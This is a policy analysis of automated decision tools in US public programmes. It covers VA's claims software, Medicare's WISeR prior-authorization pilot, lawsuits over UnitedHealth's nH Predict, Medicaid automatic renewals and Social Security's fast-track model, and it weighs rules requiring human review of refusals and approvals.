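VA and its critics both claim more than they can show. Devlin credited automated tools with better accuracy and faster decisions, largely because the improvements came as VA used them more. Slaven rejected the same kind of evidence when it pointed to errors. A Democratic congressional aide told The Beam that the decline in quality "can be directly attributed" to ADS, and John Niles, a lawyer for veterans, said there could be "no doubt" that the tool was a contributing cause. But VA's published statistics do not separate software mistakes from human ones.

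VA could probably settle much of this argument because it introduced ADS for some conditions and offices before others. An analyst could compare, for example, asthma claims from offices that had the tool with those from offices that did not yet have it. If reviewers sent back more claims from the offices with ADS, and the gap appeared only after the tool arrived, the case against ADS would be much stronger.

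### How evidence goes missing

Individual cases show how software can lead to a bad decision, but not how often. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals within VA, reviewed an asthma claim that the agency had denied without giving the veteran an asthma exam. The judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the service treatment records, ruled that VA had failed in its duty to assist, and sent the claim back.

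In a 2024 case, VA had proposed cutting a veteran's compensation for hearing loss in both ears. A review found that an automated system had missed relevant evidence in the file. After the veteran submitted more medical records, the rating went up instead.

If VA's account of its process is right, one employee was responsible for the refusal and another for the proposed cut. Neither corrected for what the software had missed. The asthma case is especially troubling because anyone who checked should have noticed the missing exam.

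The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, visited regional offices in Chicago, Louisville and Puerto Rico in 2025. Employees there described similar failures, saying the tool often overlooked details and failed to extract critical evidence. AFGE's *Statement for the Record* (2026), from the union that represents claims processors, describes automated screening of private medical records that takes 15 to 30 days, during which staff cannot start on the records. The union says the screening misidentifies the conditions a veteran is claiming and sometimes marks claims as ready for a decision when they are not. It is unclear from the statement whether ADS is responsible, and the union has an interest in its members' jobs. But wrongly marking a claim as ready is the kind of mistake that would produce a duty-to-assist error.

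People lose evidence too. At the July hearing, Rep. Tom Barrett, the subcommittee's chairman, described a veteran who had claimed 14 conditions on a slightly misformatted form. The software could not read the form and passed it to an employee, who entered only the first condition. Derek Herbert, a VA benefits official, replied that the automation had worked as intended and the employee had made the mistake, according to *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing in VA Subcommittee* (2026), from Barrett's office. Herbert could not say where VA's error statistics would count the 13 missing conditions.

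The Beam's investigation opens with Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine. VA refused his claims for most of his conditions, but a higher-level review found errors in collecting his medical evidence, and he eventually received compensation for some of those conditions. His case shows why review matters, but The Beam does not report that ADS caused the errors, and people alone could have made them.

### Fewer people and daily quotas

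A rater can correct the tool only if she has time to read more than its summary. VA has lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on Barrett's subcommittee. The remaining examiners have production quotas, and Budzinski said VA "routinely punishes" people who miss them.

VA is supposed to reduce an employee's quota when its computers fail, but the union says managers do this inconsistently. In the union's simplified example, an employee must finish eight claims in eight hours. If the system is down for an hour, her quota should fall to seven. If her manager leaves it at eight, she has 52 and a half minutes for each claim instead of an hour, and the easiest way to make up the difference is to trust the summary. Staff who correct the software's mistakes also have less time to decide other claims, and Budzinski said some feel like an "unpaid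 software tester".

Devlin told Congress that automation saves employees time by putting the information in front of them "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records", MeriTalk reported. But VA also relies on raters to check the full file when the summary is incomplete, which means reading the pages that automation was supposed to let them skip.

Veterans have benefited from faster decisions. The average time to complete a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days in early 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). The backlog, which VA defines as claims pending more than 125 days, fell by 66% to below 90,000. Not all of this can be credited to ADS, because VA also changed how it assigned staff and work. A faster decision also does little for a veteran who is denied and has to appeal because VA didn't order an exam.

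### Claims that no person decides

VA's automated grants to veterans' survivors are partly comparable to disability claims. The roughly 8,000 defective "pension" decisions or letters raised at the July hearing came from these grants, not from disability claims.

In its April 2026 report, the VA Office of Inspector General found that the evidence supported most of the grants but that nearly all the paperwork was defective. None of the 160 decisions it sampled listed the evidence properly, and 145 of the letters omitted findings in the survivor's favour. These omissions can matter because such findings generally bind VA in any future review. A widow who disputes the date her payments began, for example, should not have to prove again that she was married to the veteran.

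Errors that affected payments were less common. The inspector general found nine in the sample and estimated that they occurred in at least 2% of about 8,100 grants, resulting in at least $2.7 million in payments that were too high, too low or not due at all. The report's central estimate was about 5%, but the sample was small. In one case, the software granted benefits because the veteran had service-connected high blood pressure, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition that affects the arteries of the lungs, according to WFDD (2026). A trained employee would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

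In April 2020 a VA analyst reported one of the other problems, that the software listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and the inspector general later found similar errors in a check of 20 more decisions from autumn 2025. VA's quality reviews had missed the problem because they mostly tested whether the software followed its instructions and reached the right result, and did not test whether the letters met the law.

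VA disputes part of this, saying that the automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that checks on software need not match those on staff, because software following fixed rules does not vary as people do. That is a reasonable argument for different checks, but a program can consistently omit the same finding from every letter, so somebody still has to compare the letters with the law. VA agreed to revise its checks and planned to improve the letters by the end of October 2026.

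Human decisions can be worse where more is at stake. In August 2026 the inspector general reported that claims processors had mishandled an estimated 9,300 of 27,100 cases involving cuts to disability pay (about 34%), according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*. Some veterans and families did not receive the advance notice that federal law requires. The two reports cover different work and count different mistakes, so they can't show whether people or software are more accurate. But leaving a line out of a letter granting benefits usually does less harm than cutting someone's income without proper warning.

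### What a ban would change

The PACT Act already contained a mild human-decision rule. Under its principles, automation should not run from end to end, and claims processors should continue to make the decisions to grant benefits. A week before the act became law, VA's lawyers advised that these principles were aspirational because Congress had written "should" instead of "must". In their view, VA only had to submit a modernisation plan describing how it intended to incorporate them. VA kept granting survivors' claims automatically, and did not tell Congress in the plan or its 2024 supplement that some grants involved no person.

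A funding ban such as Gosar's would bind VA, but if VA's account is accurate, it would change almost nothing for now. ADS could still collect the records, write the summary and judge whether a veteran needs an exam. The ban would not have prohibited the refusal in the asthma case, even though that refusal broke the duty to assist.

The ban would matter more once ADS covers 90% of claims. VA could then be tempted to let ADS grant or deny the simplest claims alone, particularly with fewer examiners, and the ban would prevent that. But VA could comply by giving each rater a finished draft and very little time to read it, and automation bias would lead raters to approve many of those drafts unchanged.

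The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a large veterans' organisation, has proposed a rule that would cover the earlier steps. In *PACT Act Implementation*, Orto asked on its behalf that a qualified employee review everything AI produces or helps to produce before VA acts on it. Under this rule, an employee would have to confirm that Cole's file was complete before it went to a rater. She would also have to approve every exam order, including those that software can now send within a day, so veterans who plainly need an exam might wait longer for it.

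A narrower rule could require the rater, before refusing a claim, to check the original records and confirm that VA has ordered any exam the veteran needs. VA could still use the software to speed up exams and approvals. The check would add time to every refusal, but it would address the errors that higher-level reviewers are now finding before the veteran loses months to an appeal.

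## How has the rule worked for medical care under Medicare and private insurance?

Under the WISeR pilot, a clinician must review every refusal, but software may approve a request alone. In the first six months, patients in the six pilot states received noticeably fewer of the treatments included in the pilot, and nobody yet knows how many of the missing treatments they needed. It is also unclear how carefully the clinicians read the files. Private Medicare Advantage plans also promise that humans will make decisions, and patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana, alleging that they broke that promise.

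### The path of a request

The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lists steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, operations to fuse bones in the neck, skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal, and the knee arthroscopy that Robert Hale wants. CMS left out emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay.

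According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, a different company handles each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

Hale's surgeon can send the request to Innovaccer directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare's bills in Ohio. Innovaccer usually has three days to answer, or two if waiting could seriously endanger Hale's life or health. Its answer should come with a tracking number, which the surgeon's office puts on the bill. A surgeon who resubmits a refused request can ask to discuss it with a clinician before the company decides again.

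The surgeon may also operate without requesting prior authorization. Medicare's contractor then holds the bill while Innovaccer reviews it, which can take weeks or months. A clinician has to examine every claim in this kind of review, including those Medicare goes on to pay. If Innovaccer finds the operation unnecessary, Medicare refuses to pay for it and for certain related charges.

CMS describes the clinician's role in two ways that do not quite match. In its answers to common questions, CMS promises that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation against coverage. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* has the clinician review each non-affirmation "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". The clinician starts with an open question under the first description, but under the second she is asked to confirm an existing refusal, which is when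 automation bias is most likely to affect her. The *Payment Methodology* requires her to hold an appropriate licence but sets no minimum time for the review.

### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that their refusals save. The payment for one refused request is

Payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *r* × *q*

where *B* is the benchmark, the average that Medicare spends on that treatment in that region. The discount *d* removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway, because its contractors already refused some of these claims before the pilot. The company's share is *r*, and *q* is an adjustment for accuracy and speed.

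Suppose the benchmark for Hale's operation is $5,000 and Innovaccer's share is 15%. Before any discount, a refusal earns the company $750, or $675 after a 10% cut for poor quality. In CMS's example, contractors had refused 3% of past claims, so a 3% discount lowers those payments to $727.50 and $654.75. CMS's explanation of the formula does not give the real share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, puts it at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At 20%, the refusal would earn $970 after the discount and before any quality cut.

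If Innovaccer approves the operation, it earns nothing and still bears the cost of the review.

CMS has tried to make careless refusals unprofitable. It pays the company only once for the same patient, treatment and provider within 120 days, however many times the surgeon resubmits, and the company must cover the cost of each new review. If the surgeon resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year to see whether the refusal stands. It takes the money back if a later appeal succeeds. A company that refused a persistent surgeon without good reason would probably lose money on the case.

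But these safeguards work only if somebody challenges the refusal. If Hale decides to go without the procedure, the surgeon does not resubmit and there is no claim to appeal. Innovaccer keeps its $727.50 whether or not the refusal was right, and only an audit by CMS could count the mistake against it.

The audits count toward the quality score, but a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%, according to records EFF obtained. Suppose a company has 1,000 refusals that qualify for payment at $727.50 each, or $727,500 in all. A 10% cut would cost it $72,750. Another 112 refusals at the reduced rate would more than make up for that, as long as nobody overturned them. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the pilot, so deterrence depends mainly on whether CMS would take those steps.

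### CMS's case for the pilot

The surgeon also has a financial interest, since Medicare pays him for operating on Hale's knee. Original Medicare has rarely required prior approval, and CMS argues that some providers take advantage of this. Mehmet Oz said the pilot would get patients the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you", according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Refusing an unnecessary operation also spares the patient its risks, such as bleeding and infection.

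Skin substitutes are CMS's best example. KFF, a health research organisation, found that Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, as Financial Express reports. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent nationally on the WISeR services in 2024. The other services cost about $2 billion, so total spending is a much weaker reason to review steroid injections or knee operations. Medicare could also reduce its spending on skin substitutes by paying less for them, without examining patients' medical records.

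CMS has some evidence that prior authorization works. It already required approval for certain outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and nose reshaping. Medicare spending on five of them fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, according to CMS. An evaluation of a similar programme for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

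Unlike WISeR, those programmes did not pay reviewers a share of the savings. CMS calls this payment approach novel and acknowledges that the evidence for using advanced technology in these reviews is "nascent". WISeR therefore tests prior authorization, AI and a new financial incentive at once, and the earlier results support only prior authorization.

CMS also intends to give a "gold card" to doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests, so they could skip both prior authorization and the review of bills. CMS planned to begin this in July 2026, but TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* still listed it among the agency's plans that autumn.

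### A hurried start

CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it about six months later. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. The company said it would "auto-affirm" all requests until the software was ready, since CMS would not postpone the start. EFF published the warning in September 2026 with about 1,000 pages of other records.

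If Hale's surgeon had applied in those first weeks, Innovaccer might have approved the operation without any person or working program checking whether he needed it. That approval would have complied with the human-decision rule, which covers only refusals. Innovaccer would have earned nothing from it, so the company had good reason to finish the software.

Ohio's doctors faced delays even with automatic approval. In March, one complained of waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. A doctor's office needs that number to bill Medicare, so an approval is of little use to a patient without it. Another doctor described watching three patients cry at the bedside because no answer had come. Innovaccer's portal did not fully work for weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

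Other companies had trouble too. The status reports that EFF released show that companies failed to answer a significant number of requests within 72 hours and left one unanswered for 83 days. In Arizona, Zyter approved treatments, but the tracking numbers often arrived days later, and Medicare refused to pay doctors who had billed without them. TechTarget reports that within three months of the launch, CMS had demanded information or an improvement plan from at least four of the six companies.

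Washington State has the most detailed figures on how this affected patients. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from the state, collected data from 16 hospitals. Procedures that had previously been approved within about two weeks now took four to eight weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. The University of Washington's medical system alone had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections because of the pilot, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Hospitals have a financial interest in this complaint because they lose income when procedures are delayed, but the companies' late answers in EFF's records support it.

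Some patients lost time to the new paperwork. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for years to get an injection in his spine. In February 2026 he arrived and learned that he now needed approval, so he had to come back about a month later. The two trips took ten hours, CBS News reports. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, but he did not go.

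Faulty portals, missing numbers and a rushed schedule caused these problems rather than bad medical judgment by software, and a rule about who signs a refusal could not have prevented them.

### Approvals in Texas and refusals in Washington

In the most widely quoted result, Cohere approved about 62% of requests in Texas on first submission and 84% "after physician review". PYMNTS takes both figures from Washington Post Intelligence, a research service of the newspaper. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as an estimate by federal and company officials.

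Out of 100 requests, 62 succeeded at first, 22 succeeded later and 16 failed. How to interpret the 22 depends on what "physician review" meant. Cohere's clinicians could have looked at the 38 requests its software had not approved and approved 22 of them, or 58%, which would be good evidence that they were doing more than signing refusals. Or Cohere could have refused all 38, then reversed 22 of the refusals after the patients' doctors sent more records or argued the case by phone. In that case, the later approvals would be due mostly to those doctors' persistence.

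The second meaning seems slightly more likely for at least some of the cases, because HEALTH CARE un-covered writes that the 62% gained approval on the doctor's "first try". It also fits what Brian Covino, Cohere's chief medical officer, says in Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026) about refusals in general, which is that many happen because the doctor's office did not send enough information. Cohere's software can, for instance, detect that a scan is missing and request it at once. Covino says such prompts have reduced missing information by 30% to 40%.

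Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, according to KFF. WISeR's lower approval rate is not necessarily a fault, because CMS chose treatments it already suspected were overused. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre that runs the pilot, said he expected some difference at the outset. Nobody has published an independent check of whether the 16 refusals in every 100 were correct.

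Refusals were more numerous elsewhere. Two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. CMS required Virtix to submit an improvement plan. The number of patients affected may be lower, since a doctor can submit the same request several times and some requests were presumably approved later.

CMS could clear up much of this, because its rules allow it to collect data on each company's approvals, refusals, resubmissions and reversals. When Think Global Health asked about refusals, Humata and Cohere referred the question to CMS.

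### Keith Magnuson's refusal

Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who used to walk six miles a day and can now barely manage 100 yards. His spinal canal has narrowed and presses on the nerves. His doctor recommended a small operation to relieve the pressure. In late February 2026, the pilot refused one part of the treatment plan, which he said effectively blocked the operation.

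Under CMS's rules, AI should not be what denies a patient care. If Virtix followed them, a licensed clinician reviewed Magnuson's request before the company refused it. Many people would still say that AI refused an old man his operation. RISE's *New report*, a summary of the Washington Post Intelligence findings, uses similar language about an Arizona patient with severe back pain who waited through two "AI-generated denials". Covino says that Cohere never uses AI to deny care and that this is "non-negotiable".

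Both descriptions can be honest accounts of the same event. Suppose the software finds that a request does not meet one of Medicare's criteria and does not approve it. A clinician receives the file with that criterion marked as unmet, agrees, and signs. The company can truthfully say that a person refused the request, even though the patient reasonably suspects that the software made the decision. Magnuson would need to know whether the clinician had experience with spines, which records she opened, and whether she would have noticed if the software had missed something. Magnuson could not learn any of this from the rule that a clinician must review the refusal.

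The refusal may also have been correct. A doctor's recommendation alone does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. Fu's account gives the patient's side of the dispute, and the case file is private.

### Fewer treatments

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University, made the first broad measurement of the pilot's effect. They compared the change in the six states after the launch with the change in the rest of the country over the same months, so a nationwide fall in steroid injections, for example, would not count as an effect of WISeR.

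Visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the rest of the country, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Injections are much more common than the other services, so the two results imply an overall fall of about 16%. TechTarget gives an overall fall of about 20%, which is close to the figure for the other services alone.

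The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that WISeR caused the drop, because services outside the pilot showed no significant change. As Neprash said, it cannot show whether the pilot stopped waste or necessary care. It also covers only January to June, when the delays were probably at their worst, so an injection delayed from June to August counts as a lost treatment. Other patients may have gone to another state for treatment, and Curry, the Oklahoma farmer, said he might go to Kansas in future.

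Part of the fall probably comes from doctors not sending requests. A clinic that finds the process slow may stop offering a treatment or choose another one. Requiring a clinician to review refusals doesn't help those patients, because nothing was refused. This deterrence would be useful if it mainly affected doctors who had been doing unnecessary procedures, but it could just as easily affect small practices with too few staff to handle the forms.

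### Congress and the plans to expand

CMS started WISeR by publishing a notice under a law that lets it test new ways of paying for care. In May 2026, a GAO finding that the notice is a rule apparently opened the way for Congress to vote on the pilot. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn an agency's rule by a simple majority in each house, though the president can veto the result. One effect of the notice is that Medicare will deny a claim that follows a non-affirmation, according to the Senate record of May 14, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

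In July, a Senate attempt to end the WISeR pilot failed by 46 votes to 50. The vote followed party lines, with Republicans defending the pilot, according to TechTarget. Two months later, members of both parties introduced the Doctors Not AI Act in the House. A Republican can support the pilot and still want a doctor behind every refusal, which CMS says it already provides. Democrats who voted to end WISeR objected both to the use of AI and to adding prior authorization to a programme that had mostly done without it.

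CMS has remained under pressure since the vote. EFF released its first records in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on October 27. EFF argues that having a person in the process is probably not enough, because the person also needs time to evaluate requests and the authority to override the software.

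CMS nevertheless plans to add services. A planning document from June 2025 lists possible additions that would need faster answers, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport, according to EFF. CMS may never adopt them, but it justified the first list partly on the grounds that those treatments could safely wait. If a company takes two weeks to decide on a request for a knee operation, the patient is in pain for longer, but the same delay in cancer treatment could shorten the patient's life.

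### nH Predict and the lawsuits over private plans

The main dispute in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a program developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth has owned since 2020. The program compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients and predicts how many days of care she will need in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The plan decides how many of those days to pay for. Unlike the companies in WISeR, which mostly decide whether a treatment may begin, a plan that follows nH Predict too closely can stop paying while the patient is still in the facility.

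The families of two deceased UnitedHealth members sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023. Members of Humana, which also used the program, sued it in Kentucky the next month. One of the deceased UnitedHealth members, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care while he still needed it, and that they spent about $150,000 on it before he died.

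According to the complaint, UnitedHealth expected employees to keep patients' stays very close to the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. If that is true, the employees were not free to disagree with the prediction. A meaningful decision requires that freedom, and a doctor's signature on the refusal would not have restored it.

The plaintiffs also claim that patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* reports a similar claim about an unnamed large Medicare Advantage insurer and describes it as the plaintiffs' evidence of a high error rate. But the win rate doesn't show how often refusals are wrong overall, because few patients appeal. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, about 0.2% of members do. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those 180 people should have received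 care sooner, but people tend to appeal when their case is strong, so the share of wrong refusals among the other 99,800 could be much lower. It could also be high, because many patients in nursing homes are too ill to appeal.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps staff, families and facilities plan a patient's care, and says its physicians decide coverage under Medicare's criteria. Humana says it keeps a human in the loop and that only physicians make adverse decisions.

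In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed the other two, which were based on the insurance contract, to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so it might have broken its contract if software made them instead. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's long appeals process. In August 2025 a federal court in Kentucky also let part of the case against Humana proceed.

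The Minnesota ruling could help patients whom state insurance laws do not protect. An insurer that promises its members that doctors decide may have to keep that promise, even if no statute required it to make one. Insurers could avoid this by writing vaguer documents, though the federal rules on Medicare Advantage would still require a professional to review a refusal.

Neither ruling established that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, because at that stage the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual account is true and decides only whether it would give them a legal claim. To prove that account, the plaintiffs would need to show what happened inside the companies, such as how often the physicians departed from the predicted date and what happened to employees who recommended a longer stay.

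A Senate subcommittee that investigated Medicare Advantage obtained some internal records. In its October 2024 report, as quoted by Mondaq, it accused insurers of "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth was changing other parts of its review process in the same years, so the figures do not show how much of the increase nH Predict caused.

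## Should approvals also need a person?

Most American rules on AI in health insurance require a person only for refusals, and under WISeR software may approve an operation without a clinician's review. Gosar's amendment would require a person for approvals of veterans' claims too. Letting software approve claims alone is usually sensible if applicants get everything the law allows them and the agency can afford the mistaken approvals. It is much riskier if the software also sets the amount, or if the people it doesn't approve lose their benefits without a person checking.

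### Who bears the mistake

If Medicare wrongly refuses Robert Hale's knee operation, he stays in pain, whereas a wrong approval costs Medicare perhaps $5,000, a very small sum for a programme of its size. The difference in harm is greater for disability benefits, because someone with no income may lose their home before an appeal succeeds, and back pay will not restore it.

A wrong approval can also hurt Hale, since an unnecessary operation still carries a risk of infection. But at least one doctor, his surgeon, has examined him and recommended the operation, even if that surgeon earns money by operating. When software approves a benefit claim by itself, only the applicant has judged the claim.

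Wrong refusals are also more likely to be discovered than wrong approvals. Hale's surgeon can resubmit and Dana Cole can appeal, but hardly anyone appeals a payment they should not have received. VA's count of evidence errors depends on appeals, so it would miss nearly all of the agency's wrong approvals, which can continue for years unless the agency looks for them.

### Forty minutes or sixty-seven

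Suppose an agency's staff spend an average of 40 minutes on each of 10,000 claims, or 400,000 minutes in all. If software approves the 4,000 clearest claims instead, the same staff have about 67 minutes for each of the other 6,000. But if 2% of the software's approvals are wrong, the agency makes 80 wrong approvals.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how staff use the extra 27 minutes. Suppose that without the extra time they would refuse 3,000 of the remaining claims, 150 of them wrongly. If a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong approval, the change reduces total harm if the extra time prevents more than 20 of those 150 wrong refusals. That seems achievable, though the evidence that more time helps reviewers is mostly indirect. The change also probably adds fewer than 80 wrong approvals, because staff would have wrongly approved some of the same claims.

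But the clearest claims were presumably the quickest to decide. If they took only 20 minutes each, staff were already spending about 53 minutes on each harder claim, so the gain is 13 minutes, not 27. The agency may also cut staff. If it cuts 40% of them because software now handles 40% of the claims, the rest will have 40 minutes for each harder claim, down from about 53.

### What a wrong approval can cost

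Eighty wrongly approved operations at $5,000 each would cost $400,000. Eighty wrongly approved benefits of $1,000 a month would cost $9.6 million over ten years. VA disability compensation often lasts for life, which is a good argument for Gosar's wider rule. But a wrong refusal of the same benefit costs the applicant just as much, so the larger sums justify hiring more staff, or checking approvals again after a year before the losses grow, rather than moving staff from refusals to approvals.

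Fraud could make the 2% figure too low. An agency would normally get that figure by testing the software on past claims, filed by people who did not know what it looked for. If a certain phrase in a doctor's letter reliably produces an approval, dishonest applicants will find out and use it. To detect this, the agency could have staff recheck a random 400 of the 4,000 approvals. At 40 minutes each, the rechecks would take 16,000 minutes and still leave 64 minutes for each of the other claims. At a 2% error rate, staff should find about eight errors, and if they found 30, the agency would know something had changed.

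A mistaken approval can also hurt the person who receives it. If software wrongly grants someone $900 a month and the agency notices two years later, she may owe $21,600 that she has already spent on rent. The Social Security Administration recovered about $645 million in overdue debts after it restarted a programme that collects them from tax refunds and other federal payments, according to AMAC's *SSA Reports Shorter Wait Times, Smaller Disability Backlog in 2026* (2026). Some people owe money because they did not report a change in their income, so that total does not measure official mistakes. But an agency that can recover mistaken payments from recipients has less reason to prevent the mistakes.

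Some approvals are partial refusals. Suppose Cole's blood pressure readings support a 40% rating, but the software misses several of them and grants 20%. VA has approved her claim, but she will receive less each month than she should. If the law required a person only when VA denied a claim outright, software could set her rating without one. Australia's aged-care algorithm has the same effect on a larger scale, because it mostly decides how much support people get, not whether they get any.

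People whose claims go to a reviewer may also face more scepticism. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 claims are valid, and the software approves 3,920 of them along with 80 invalid ones. That leaves 3,080 valid claims among the other 6,000, so a reviewer who used to see seven valid claims in every ten now sees about five. She has some reason to be more doubtful, but the software may not have approved a particular claim only because it could not read a scan. If she treats the lack of an approval as evidence against the claim, the applicant suffers for the software's limitations. Telling her what the software could not confirm would help, because she could then look for it herself.

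### Medicaid's automatic renewals

Medicaid already uses automatic approvals on a very large scale, since states must renew coverage from existing data, such as wage records, where they can. Someone whose coverage the state renews in this way receives a notice and does not have to return anything unless the notice contains a mistake, according to CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023). (CHIP is a related programme for children.)

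If the data are not enough, the state sends a form that asks only for what is missing. People who qualify on income alone generally have at least 30 days to return it. Someone who does not return the form can lose coverage even if she still qualifies. Officials call this a procedural termination.

States automatically renewed coverage for 2.45 million of the about 7.26 million people due for Medicaid or CHIP renewal in September 2023, according to CMS's *National Summary of Outcomes of Medicaid and CHIP Unwinding-Related Renewals* (2023). That was about a third of those due and 63% of those who kept their coverage. Staff handle some of these automatic renewals. In KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, a survey of state officials, just over half the states reported that the computer system completed at least 50% of them without staff.

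If a caseworker had spent ten minutes on each automatic renewal that September, the reviews would have taken about 408,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,700 people. They would have had to come from offices that already struggle with new applications. In the median state, 21.9% of applicants waited more than 30 days in early 2026, up from 17.8% a year before, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026).

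Automatic renewal also keeps people covered. In 2023 a six-person federal technology team began helping states automate more of their renewals. *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* (Barofsky, Herd, Giannella and colleagues, 2025) compares four of these states with others and estimates that the help raised automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points and all renewals by 7.7 points. This implies that a little over a third of the extra automatic renewals went to people who would otherwise have lost coverage, while the rest saved paperwork for people who would have renewed anyway. These figures do not measure how many of the extra renewals went to people who no longer qualified. One of the researchers had worked on the federal team.

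The best-known failure of the system involved people it should have approved. In August 2023 CMS warned that some states had programmed their computers to renew whole households together, although each member has to be judged separately. For example, a mother and her eight-year-old son might have an income of 180% of the federal poverty line. In most states, the limit for an adult like her is 133% or lower, but the median limit for children is 255%. The wage records should have been enough to renew the boy's coverage, but the system sent a form covering both of them. If his mother threw it away because she knew she earned too much, he lost his coverage too.

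Twenty-nine states and Washington, D.C., reported this fault, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. The agency told CBS News that a significant number of them were children but could not give a figure.

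The boy lost his coverage because the software failed to approve him and a form did not come back. The software never found him ineligible. Checking the automatic approvals would not have revealed the fault, because it did not affect the people the software approved. But a person checking the terminations could have seen from the wage records that he still qualified. CMS offered states almost the same check as a temporary remedy. If a household did not return its form, state staff could review each member and renew those who still qualified. A law that required a person only for "denials" might not have helped him, because a state could argue that it had closed an incomplete file rather than denied him coverage.

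More people may soon depend on these forms. From January 2027, many adults who gained Medicaid when their states expanded it will have to show that they work, study or volunteer. They will also have to renew their coverage twice a year instead of once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). States may wait until July before refusing anyone under the new rule. The federal government wants states to confirm people's work from existing data where possible, according to Boston 25 News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*. Wage records can confirm a job but not volunteering at a food bank, so a volunteer may have to provide proof herself.

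### Social Security's fast track

The Social Security Administration uses software to find disability claims that it will probably approve, but a person still decides them. A predictive model scores each application when a local office sends it to the state agency that will judge it, according to the Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024). The model selects cases in which the applicant is very likely to be disabled and the evidence should be easy to obtain. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) explains that an experienced examiner receives each selected case within one working day and judges it by the usual standards.

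The model selected 148,102 cases in fiscal year 2020, 7.1% of the total. The median time to a decision was 13 days for these cases and 100 days for others. Speed matters because many of these applicants die soon after applying. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and won approval, 32.1% of those on the fast track died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others.

The model can also miss people. It relies on what staff type into the application, and the agency warns them to be careful with abbreviations because the software needs complete information. A dying applicant with a badly worded entry could end up in the ordinary queue and might die before receiving a decision, even though nobody refused her claim.

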